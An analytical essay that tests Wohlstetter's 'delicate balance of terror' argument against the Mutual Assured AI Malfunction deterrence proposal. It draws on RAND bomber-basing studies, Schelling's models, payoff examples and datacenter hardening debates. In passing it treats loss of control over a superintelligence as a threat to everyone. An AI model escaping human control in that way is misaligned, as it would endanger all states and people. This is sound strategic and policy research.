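# Wohlstetter's "delicate balance of terror" as an objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

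## Wohlstetter's 1959 argument and the MAIM proposal

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that are developing advanced artificial intelligence. Each state would refrain from trying to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) and modelled it on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

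Albert Wohlstetter was among the most influential doubters of the nuclear standoff at the time. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did much of its research for the US Air Force. RAND issued his essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in November 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. Wohlstetter argued that the existence of nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack, and that weapons an enemy can destroy on the ground may give that enemy a reason to attack. Under MAIM, states would deliberately keep their most ambitious AI projects open to attack. Wohlstetter wrote about bombers and missiles, so using his argument against MAIM is a reconstruction, but the two positions seem to conflict.

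### The belief in an automatic balance

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence "is not automatic." By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and most Western commentators assumed that neither would dare start a general war. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter counted Winston Churchill, Raymond Aron, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan among those who believed in some such stalemate.

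Wohlstetter's best example came from the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the ten bombers were in ten different places, he wrote, under shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Any bombers in the air at the time would have to get past an alerted air defence.

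Wohlstetter therefore distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike second. A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to hit back. A second-strike capability is the power to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing such an attack, and only this power deters. When two nuclear powers each have a second-strike capability, neither gains by attacking, a condition later named mutual assured destruction (MAD). Peacetime weapon counts are a poor guide to whether that condition holds, since one old bomb from one old aircraft could wreck many modern jets on a runway. Wohlstetter thought the US government had missed this when it responded to the Soviet Sputnik satellite by rushing its own missiles into production.

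He listed six hurdles between owning a weapon and retaliating with it. The force has to

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms getting out of hand;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate, over communications that still work;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
- get through the enemy's fighters and missiles;
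- destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these does not deter, and fixing one weakness often makes another worse. Polaris, the missile submarine then in development, would be hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Its missiles were small, so they carried few decoys and a modest warhead. Dispersal helped up to a point, beyond which it cost the defender more than the attacker. A missile costing sixteen million dollars could destroy a bomber squadron costing perhaps half a billion over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favour. The attacker could also watch the force for years and choose when to strike.

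Wohlstetter's description of deterrence as "a matter of comparative risks" bears on MAIM more directly than the points above. Soviet leaders would weigh the risk of striking against the risk of holding back, and holding back might seem more dangerous if they were losing a limited war, if revolt was spreading through their satellite states, or if they expected an American attack. A threat that usually deters a government may therefore fail if that government becomes desperate.

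### Bombers on the ground

The essay drew on several years of work on the narrower problem of where to base aircraft. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined the force that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber command, had planned for 1956. It consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions. Most would stay at 30 bases in the United States until war broke out, then move to about 70 bases overseas. The overseas bases were close to Soviet targets, which saved fuel and money but also put the bombers within easy reach of Soviet aircraft.

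The team estimated the damage from a single mass attack on the United States in which the Soviets assigned 120 bombs to destroying SAC. Without adequate warning, the Americans would lose 75 to 85 per cent of their medium bombers. With adequate warning they would lose less than 20 per cent, because crews could fly the aircraft away, but many of the American bases were too near the edge of the radar network to count on such warning. The overseas bases were more vulnerable. Five-sixths of those planned were within 100 miles of the sea, evacuation was mostly impossible, and a small number of atomic bombs would destroy most of the bombers that had survived at home.

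Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, evacuating them on warning, and using the overseas bases only for short refuelling stops, of two or three hours where the base was near enemy territory. Refuelling in the air instead would have more than tripled the cost of the same bombing campaign. They also wanted critical fixed facilities hardened against attack. They were wary of any defence that left bombers on a base at the moment of attack, because the Soviets could use more bombs against more bases and bigger bombs against stronger shelters. Evacuating the bombers worked against a much wider range of Soviet forces.

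In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) warned that even the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless against an intercontinental missile arriving with essentially no warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) proposed some fifty further measures, from wider radar coverage to shelters. The whole programme would take about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Protection was difficult and needed constant revision, but by RAND's estimate it was affordable.

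### The gun duel

The RAND staff considered a large force without protection worse than wasteful. They wrote that a Soviet leader facing one "could win if and only if he struck first," and concluded that such a force would invite the attack it was supposed to prevent.

Wohlstetter then considered two such forces facing each other. If each side could destroy the other's society and its means of retaliation by firing first, the situation would resemble a gun duel in a Western. Even if neither side wanted a fight, waiting would be extraordinarily risky, because only shooting first would offer a reasonable hope of survival. Wohlstetter saw a version of this danger in unsheltered American missiles stationed close to the Soviet Union. They could hardly survive an attack and retaliate, but they would be potent in a surprise attack, and Soviet leaders could not easily tell which use the United States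 intended.

A preemptive attack is made because the attacker believes the other side is about to attack, and a preventive attack because the attacker expects the other side to become too strong later. A duellist who draws because he sees his opponent's hand move is acting preemptively. A government that bombs a rival's unfinished weapons programme is acting preventively, and it may have years to decide.

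The economist Thomas Schelling, who also wrote for RAND, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational opponents could be driven to attack only by each one's fear of what the other feared. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

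The paper became a chapter of Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960, and the simplest model there takes only a few lines. Let peace be worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack *h*, being the victim of one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Let *P* be the chance that the opponent attacks for no good reason, through madness or error. A player who holds back can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. A player who attacks an opponent who meant to hold back can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is better as long as

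*P* < 1 − *h*.

If a successful surprise is worth half as much as peace, each player can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the other will attack irrationally. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough to make both attack. Exposed forces raise this relative value, *h*, because a surprise attack on them comes closer to complete success, so the model makes Wohlstetter's worry precise. It also limits that worry, because the players' fears do not compound in this version, and the original suspicion either crosses the threshold or changes nothing. Schelling got an upward spiral when he stopped assuming that the players calculate and instead made each more likely to shoot as the other grew more nervous.

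His remedy was to protect both sides' weapons from attack, including the enemy's. He hoped that missile submarines would prove undetectable and that both powers would have them. Cities would remain exposed. Schelling likened a stable balance of terror to the old practice of exchanging hostages, because each side's population is in the other's power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry most about reaching it through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated and many AIs design the next generation. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a state that started slightly ahead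 might end up too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Rivals would have cause for alarm whether or not the state kept control of its superintelligence. If it kept control, it might gain what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls a strategic monopoly, leaving other states subject to its will. Some of the routes to monopoly that the paper describes would undermine the second-strike capability that Wohlstetter wanted to protect. AI might reveal the position of missile submarines by making the oceans transparent, locate mobile launchers on land, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. If the state lost control, the AI could threaten everybody, and the paper treats loss of control as the likely outcome of a recursion run at full speed.

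*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments in that position will not wait. It notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The equivalent for AI is a maiming attack, which uses covert sabotage, a cyberattack or a missile to disable a rival's AI project. The paper ranks the options by severity, from espionage to wider hostilities. Maiming is preventive in the sense used above, because the attacker fears what the project will become and need not expect an imminent attack.

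MAIM depends on the claim that no state can shield its AI project from rivals. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that datacenters above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that burying them would be slow and extremely expensive. A buried datacenter would still have employees whom a rival could recruit or coerce, and computers that a rival could break into. Rivals could also interfere during construction, or threaten to retaliate against something unrelated to AI. These points are plausible, and together they make perfect safety look unattainable. But the paper discusses cost and access only in general terms. It gives no estimate, like the one for the B-47 bases, of how much a given attack would destroy and how much would survive. Wohlstetter relied largely on such estimates in arguing against the automatic balance.

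Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already the default because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A state must expect to lose its project if any rival judges the risk unacceptable. In their view this requires no prior treaty, only that "states collectively recognize their strategic situation". This sounds very much like the belief that Wohlstetter attacked, with sabotage in place of the hydrogen bomb, but they say that MAIM will require deliberate maintenance, as nuclear deterrence came to. They want states to make clear which actions will draw which response, build large datacenters away from cities, keep AI chips from smugglers, and open their projects to enough inspection that nobody attacks a datacenter running ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not want the standoff to last for decades.

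The harder conflict is over the purpose of this maintenance. The RAND studies recommended spending money so that an attack on the bombers would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues want attacks on AI projects to remain likely to succeed, and they favour agreements against fortifying datacenters, citing the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences as a precedent. They warn that even a rumour of hardening could alarm a rival, whereas Wohlstetter worried about valuable targets that a single attack could destroy. Schelling described a nuclear balance in which cities were exposed and weapons were protected. Each side can find support in it, because a datacenter used to build a superintelligence resembles both a city and a weapon in some ways.

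## Whether a vulnerable datacenter invites attack as a vulnerable bomber base did

How far Wohlstetter's argument applies to MAIM depends mostly on whether a datacenter is more like a bomber or a city. The argument below states the objection in numbered premises.

1. If a first strike can destroy each side's means of attack, each side has a reason to strike first in a crisis.
2. MAIM would leave each side's most advanced AI projects open to destruction by a first strike.
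3. Those projects are an important part of each side's means of attack.
4. So MAIM would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Premise 1 is Wohlstetter's, and premise 2 is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3.

### Mazarr's inversion argument

Michael Mazarr, who works at RAND as Wohlstetter did, is the critic who comes nearest to this objection. In his early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he wrote that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." He argues that the nuclear peace rested on each side's second-strike capability. He grants that both powers toyed with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile. Under MAIM, by contrast, the threat of a successful opening attack restrains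 everyone. Mazarr would rather make attacks on AI projects fail.

Mazarr reaches Wohlstetter's conclusion by nearly the same reasoning, but does not name him. He comes closest when he quotes an earlier essay in which he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

The earlier essay made two complaints that are hard to reconcile. It argued that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argued that the threat is destabilising, because each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake. But if there are too many datacenters to destroy, premise 2 is false and Wohlstetter's objection mostly no longer applies. The two complaints are compatible only if a government might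 attack anyway, because it misjudged how much it could destroy or thought even a short delay was worth a war. Governments do make mistakes like that, but the worry about the B-47 bases was different, because RAND calculated that an attack on them would work.

Peter Wildeford and Delaney criticised the comparison with MAD in more detail in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and asked whether MAIM shares them. Two concern retaliation. Under MAD, the ability to retaliate very likely survives a first strike, and the retaliatory strike very likely succeeds. Wildeford and Delaney gave MAIM a question mark on both features, but a cross for its lack of clear red lines. Nobody knows what attacks by advanced AI would look like or whether they would get through defences, so a state may be unable to guarantee a counterattack. The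 counterattack might also achieve little, since the victim could rebuild its datacenters or move its training runs elsewhere. These questions resemble Wohlstetter's six hurdles, though Wildeford and Delaney do not name him either.

### The target and the weapon

The main reply is that a datacenter is the target of the threat, not the weapon behind it. Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, made this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay. He thought they had read MAIM as a promise that if your AI attacks me, my AI will attack you. He wrote that MAIM instead means that rival AI projects are all vulnerable to sabotage, by whatever means a state has. He did not see why sabotaging a rival's project would in general stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

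If Khoja is right, premise 3 is false. The B-47 was both a target the Soviets would have wanted to destroy and a weapon the United States would have used to retaliate, whereas a datacenter is only a target. If a Chinese missile hit a training cluster in Texas, the United States could still retaliate with its missiles, hackers and spies.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further and write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". A state would sabotage a project because it found the project threatening, whether or not anyone had attacked that state first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The prospect of losing its project deters a state from racing, even if the state would never learn who sabotaged it. They call such attacks preemption, though in Wohlstetter's setting the attacks would count as preventive.

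This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM could not deter a race, but it does not fully answer Wohlstetter. If one side could wreck both the other's project and its means of sabotage in a single attack, it would have a working project and no rival able to interfere with it, and both sides would know the advantage of striking first. So his test still applies, but to the missiles, malware and agents that would carry out a maiming attack. American and Chinese missiles probably pass it at present. Covert access to a rival's computers is more fragile because the rival may find and close it at any time, and a government that expects to lose its access soon has some reason to use it now.

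A datacenter also gives a rival more reason to attack than a city did under MAD, though both are hostages in Schelling's terms. Destroying an enemy's city did nothing to protect one's own, whereas destroying a datacenter removes the thing the attacker fears. An AI project may also be far more dangerous to its rivals next year than it is today, which is not true of a city. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how China might expect a rival's project to end, with the Communist Party out of power or China no longer a great power.

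The first of two rejoinders in defense of premise 3 is that datacenters may come to run the forces that do the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney expect that AI systems might become the attackers, in swarms with no clear operator. If a state ran its cyber operations from the same buildings in which it trained its next model, an attack on those buildings would partly disarm it. How much this matters depends on how concentrated the cyber forces are. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster, but a finished model can run on many smaller ones, so a careful state could keep copies of its cyber agents elsewhere. It would also have its missiles. The rejoinder seems right about some kinds of cyber sabotage but mostly wrong about the rest.

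The second rejoinder is more serious. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could then block attacks, which would give it a veto over its rival's threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar contrast in a game-theoretic model. In its nuclear case, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

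where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from a nuclear war and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. Let *D* be 100 and *I* be 1. With a 90 per cent chance of success, a prize worth about 12 is enough to justify attacking. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize has to be worth 910. Protected forces deter by keeping *π* low. The model has no such brake in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The winner, if it keeps control of its AGI, dominates the loser in every domain, and the loser has no second strike.

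Hendrycks and Khoja largely share this fear, which is why they want rivals to act before anyone gets that far. But if the fear is justified, the laggard's means of sabotage will work only for a limited time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offers a hypothetical Cold War comparison, in which the United States gets a fully working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s while the Soviets still rely on bombers. The Americans would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and the Soviets would have been tempted to strike first. Wohlstetter's argument applies well to a period like that. In the AI case, the exposed forces would be the laggard's means of sabotage, and the datacenters would matter mainly because they determine how long the laggard has to act.

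### Preemptive and preventive motives in a small example

A toy calculation with invented numbers helps to separate the two motives. Two states with AI projects must each decide whether to attack the other or wait. If both wait, each gets 5. If only one attacks, and its attack also destroys the victim's means of sabotage, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 5*q*, and attacking is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q*. Waiting is therefore at least as good as attacking only if

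*q* ≥ 2/3.

As in Schelling's model, neither state wants a war, but each will attack if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to attack. The motive is purely preemptive, as in the gun duel.

Now suppose that the victim can always maim back, so that a lone attack leaves both states with 2. The datacenters are as exposed as before, and the only change is that the means of sabotage now survive. Attacking is then worth 2 whatever the rival does. Waiting is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 2 if there is any chance that the rival waits. A nervous government can be badly wrong about its rival and still lose nothing by waiting, because it gets 2 even if it is hit first.

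Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, reaches a more pessimistic result. It models the United States and China as players in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. The first version of the example becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if the lone attacker's payoff rises from 4 to 6. Secure means of sabotage would still help, because an attacker that always faces retaliation never receives the payoff of 6. In later versions of Root's model, the possibility of preemptive strikes makes matters worse, as Wohlstetter would have expected.

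The preventive motive is harder to remove. Suppose one state is well ahead, and the laggard's payoff is 1 if it waits and the leader finishes its superintelligence, but 2 if it attacks, even after the leader retaliates. The laggard then attacks. It does so even though it doesn't fear being attacked itself, so making every state's means of sabotage more secure doesn't change its decision.

MAIM restrains the leader only if the laggard would rather attack than wait. The leader's payoff is 5 if it holds back and 2 if it races and is maimed, so it holds back when it knows the laggard would attack. Supporters of MAIM could remove the danger that worried Wohlstetter by protecting the means of sabotage, but they would have to keep the danger of preventive strikes, which Bertrand Russell had proposed.

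Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this second danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. If states are rational and do nothing to cooperate, they write, "escalation is unavoidable." They suggest that a country such as Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Their reply seems fair about the motive for attack. But MAIM would also deliberately keep attacks easy, and governments are probably quicker to launch an easy attack than a hard one.

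The result also depends on the example's numbers, most of which critics have disputed. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a state which halts its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, since both lose the programme. In the example, holding back would then be worth about 2 to the leader, so the leader might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it could steer a determined rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. The comparison also seems to leave out some benefits of holding back, such as keeping an ordinary AI industry and avoiding a war. A government that believed superintelligence was months away might give these benefits little weight.

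Maiming attacks might also fail. If a failed attack leaves the laggard with 0, because it has started a conflict and the leader finishes anyway, attacking beats waiting only when it has a better than even chance of success. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the reprisal could be far worse than sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to a nuclear reprisal. Fear of reprisal would make the laggard less likely to attack, but it would also weaken deterrence, because the leader would be less worried about an attack.

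Mazarr disagrees most with the payoff of 1 for a laggard who waits. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state impose its will on the rest. If waiting is worth 3 to the laggard instead of 1, it has no reason to attack, and MAIM depends on it having one. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Khoja answers that an intelligence recursion could turn those months into a large gap in capability. If he is wrong, the motive for a preventive attack may never become strong enough to start a war or to sustain MAIM.

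### Whether the nuclear balance was ever delicate

The argument so far assumes premise 1, that exposed forces give each side a reason to strike first. Some critics disputed this even for bombers. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, a pioneer of operational research, objected in 1961 that Wohlstetter and like-minded American strategists had greatly exaggerated the chances of a successful surprise attack. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued from the 1980s onwards that even a small nuclear force deters, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying all of it, and a few warheads landing on cities would outweigh anything the attacker could gain.

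The practical difficulties support them, at least for modern arsenals. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists what an attacker would have to do at the same time, including finding and destroying every missile submarine and preventing the enemy from launching on warning. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, said that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads and that nobody can rehearse such an attack in advance. He added that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate it. Nobody attacked the exposed American bombers of the 1950s either, but that is weaker evidence because the Americans were working to protect them, partly on RAND's advice.

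Winter-Levy described a disagreement among specialists over whether a partly successful first strike is worthwhile, which affects how much of Wohlstetter's worry still applies. Most academics hold that an attacker who destroyed 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would gain nothing useful, because the other 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who holds that view and believes war is coming has a reason to strike first.

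Waltz's reassurance does not transfer easily to datacenters, because it rests on what the surviving weapons could do. A nuclear attacker has to destroy practically all of the enemy's weapons, since one surviving bomber might destroy Moscow. A saboteur can leave a datacenter standing and still succeed, as long as the AI project is slowed enough. Governments would therefore need much less confidence of success to try a maiming attack than to try a nuclear first strike, unless they expected a nuclear reply.

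But if Waltz was right, the case for MAIM is weaker too. A few warheads should protect a laggard from a rival with superintelligence, as long as the rival cannot find or intercept them. Winter-Levy observed that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight and still struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. A laggard with such protection would have less to fear from waiting, and so less reason to sabotage its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might remove that protection. Winter-Levy thinks this depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt their nuclear forces. If it does, he expects dangerous periods of vulnerability, some of which might be hard for the threatened state to detect, because a rival could, without building anything visible, get much better at analysing the intelligence it already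 collects.

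## Hardening and dispersing datacenters

Wohlstetter proposed spending money to protect exposed bombers. Much of RAND's programme relied on warning and evacuation, but datacenters can't be evacuated. The remaining options are hardening, which makes a target difficult to destroy or penetrate, and dispersal, which spreads a capability over so many sites that a few attacks cannot disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their AI projects unfortified, while some researchers at RAND want the United States to do nearly the opposite.

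### The case against fortification

The obvious way to protect a datacenter from missiles is to build it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary datacenter and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling would be difficult because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Expanding the site or replacing its chips would also be difficult. Burial would not stop insiders, hackers or an attack during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that defending against all these threats would take effort that a state needs to keep up with its competitors.

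The delay from burying a datacenter may matter more than the added cost. If an ordinary datacenter takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives one to ten years as the likely time until AI is smarter than humans. A state that started digging now might finish too late, so competition discourages burial even without a treaty. But the burial estimates are for a whole leading project. A smaller reserve cluster holding copies of the latest models would presumably be much cheaper and would help a state recover from an attack.

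Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 as a precedent for agreements not to fortify datacenters. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, and a later protocol cut this to one. Each side would have seen a nationwide defence by the other as a threat to its ability to retaliate, and would probably have built more missiles to overcome it. The two governments reassured each other by leaving most of their territory undefended.

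The ABM Treaty is a good precedent for leaving cities exposed but a poor one for leaving weapons exposed. It allowed each side to defend a field of missile silos, as the United States did at its one site in North Dakota, and it did not stop either side from strengthening the silos themselves. In 1969 Wohlstetter had testified in favour of defending American missiles because he feared that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy them on the ground. An equivalent treaty for AI would restrict the protection of datacenters and leave states free to protect their missiles, command posts and cyber forces. That would be hard to apply to a datacenter that both trained new models and ran military ones. The ABM Treaty also lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted a wider missile defence.

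*AI 2040* also recommends keeping computing power vulnerable, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and they open their AI research to each other and delay superintelligence until 2040. Vulnerability helps enforce an agreement they have already made. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will come first and give wary governments a reason to negotiate.

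Computer security is a harder problem for MAIM than physical hardening. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach security level 5, the standard meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. Weaker security would let rivals see what a project was doing and disrupt it without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so a company's defences would have to stop criminals while still letting a foreign intelligence service in. Few levels of security would do both, and there may be none if AI makes expert hacking widely available.

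Their advice to build large datacenters far from cities would spare bystanders but would not protect the project. If anything, a remote site is a more tempting target, because the attacker can expect fewer deaths and a milder response. Delaney lists remote siting among the policies for people who favour MAIM for this reason. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College report in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* that developers already plan to put 67 per cent of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

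### Proposals to protect AI projects

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese progress, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI. To protect the AI industry, Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing, and hardening its facilities, defending them against missiles and hackers, and adding spare capacity.

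Mazarr hopes to recreate the guaranteed retaliation that he credits with keeping the nuclear peace. Hardened datacenters would contribute little to that, since a state would retaliate mostly by other means. They would provide deterrence by denial, in which an attacker holds back because it expects to fail. Denial would weaken a rival's reason to attack in a crisis, but it would also remove the threat that is supposed to stop a state from racing. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, but someone who expects a sudden leap would find it much harder to accept.

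Hiding facilities also conflicts with the rest of Mazarr's plan. If both governments conceal their datacenters well, neither gets the intelligence it wants, and each may suspect that the other is secretly rushing to build superintelligence. Hardening without concealment would partly avoid this problem, because a rival could still count the buildings and estimate how much power they used.

A second RAND proposal borrows more directly from nuclear strategy, where to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and retaliate afterwards. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilized the superpower rivalry in the Cold War. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster however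 the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

The work on countermeasures is probably closer to Wohlstetter's argument than the work on datacenters, because a state that protects its submarines and communications from AI-enabled attack can retaliate even if it loses every training cluster. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that countermeasures developed over years may be useless against a rival whose research suddenly runs at machine speed, in which case surviving the transition would only delay defeat.

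A government could also protect its datacenters without building anything, by threatening all-out retaliation against any maiming attack. Khoja raised this possibility in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay. He called it "effective hardening" and considered it plausible but destabilising. Wildeford and Delaney had described a strategy that combined a commitment to massive retaliation with hardened projects and deliberate secrecy. They called it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

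The threat costs little and takes effect at once, but it wouldn't deter every kind of attack. A president might well go to war over a missile strike on Texas, but a threat to do so over a corrupted training run or a severed cable is much less believable, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible. Threats of retaliation would therefore tend to push attackers towards covert sabotage, which good computer security and careful staff screening would do more to stop.

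Delaney's policy recommendations for the two strategies conflict directly. Delaney says those who prefer MAIM to an American race should site datacenters remotely, limit their security, make China more aware of the risks of racing, and plan how to attack a rival's project. Those who prefer an American race should harden datacenters in advance, invest in training that can run across many sites, commit the United States to severe retaliation, and try to convince China that the United States does not mean to crush it. A government that hardened its datacenters while calling for mutual vulnerability would be following parts of both lists, and its rivals would probably give more weight to the hardening than to its statements.

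### How much an attacker would have to destroy

Mazarr claims that an attacker would face hundreds of targets, while Khoja describes the present as a time of "terrible security and few frontier datacenters". These claims seem to conflict partly because they refer to different things. Khoja means the handful of sites where companies train leading models, and Mazarr means everything an attacker would have to destroy to cripple a country's AI industry.

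*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay based on a quantitative model of physical strikes, gives each of them some support. It projects that most of each country's AI computing power will remain in a few dozen sites, because companies keep putting their chips into ever larger clusters. The plans Vogt and Kollars describe fit this projection. They include an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana and a proposed campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station. But an attacker might have to hit several data halls or grid connections at each site, so there could be hundreds of separate targets.

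Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. A Chinese government that wanted to avoid a nuclear war would therefore have to rely mainly on hackers and saboteurs, and building a datacenter inside a mountain gives little protection against them.

Iran has already struck datacenters at shorter range. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, it retaliated in part by striking three Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Vogt and Kollars report that these strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets.

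Amazon had already dispersed its equipment. It divides each cloud region into zones, far enough apart that one fire or flood should not disable two of them. According to *Odd Lots*, a blog post on cyberwar, the attack directly struck two of the three zones in the Emirates. Fire, structural damage and water from the fire-suppression systems added to the harm, dozens of services failed, and Amazon told customers to move their work out of the region. The post puts the price of such drones at about $20,000, so the cost ratio between a datacenter and a drone is much higher than the ten-to-one ratio Wohlstetter gave for bombers and missiles.

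These attacks show that ordinary datacenters are fragile, but they are weaker evidence about MAIM. Iran was already at war, and it hit regional cloud services close to its own territory, not the training clusters of a nuclear power. The cloud customers could also move their work elsewhere, while a company in the middle of a training run might not find another datacenter large enough.

Even a successful strike may do less than it seems to, because the stock of chips is growing fast. Suppose a country's stock doubles every year, an attack destroys 90 per cent of it, and new chips keep arriving on schedule. If the stock before the attack was 1 unit, the country has 0.1 left, then receives 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third.

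| Time after the attack | Stock without the attack | Stock after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | about 10 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | about 4 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | about 2 months |

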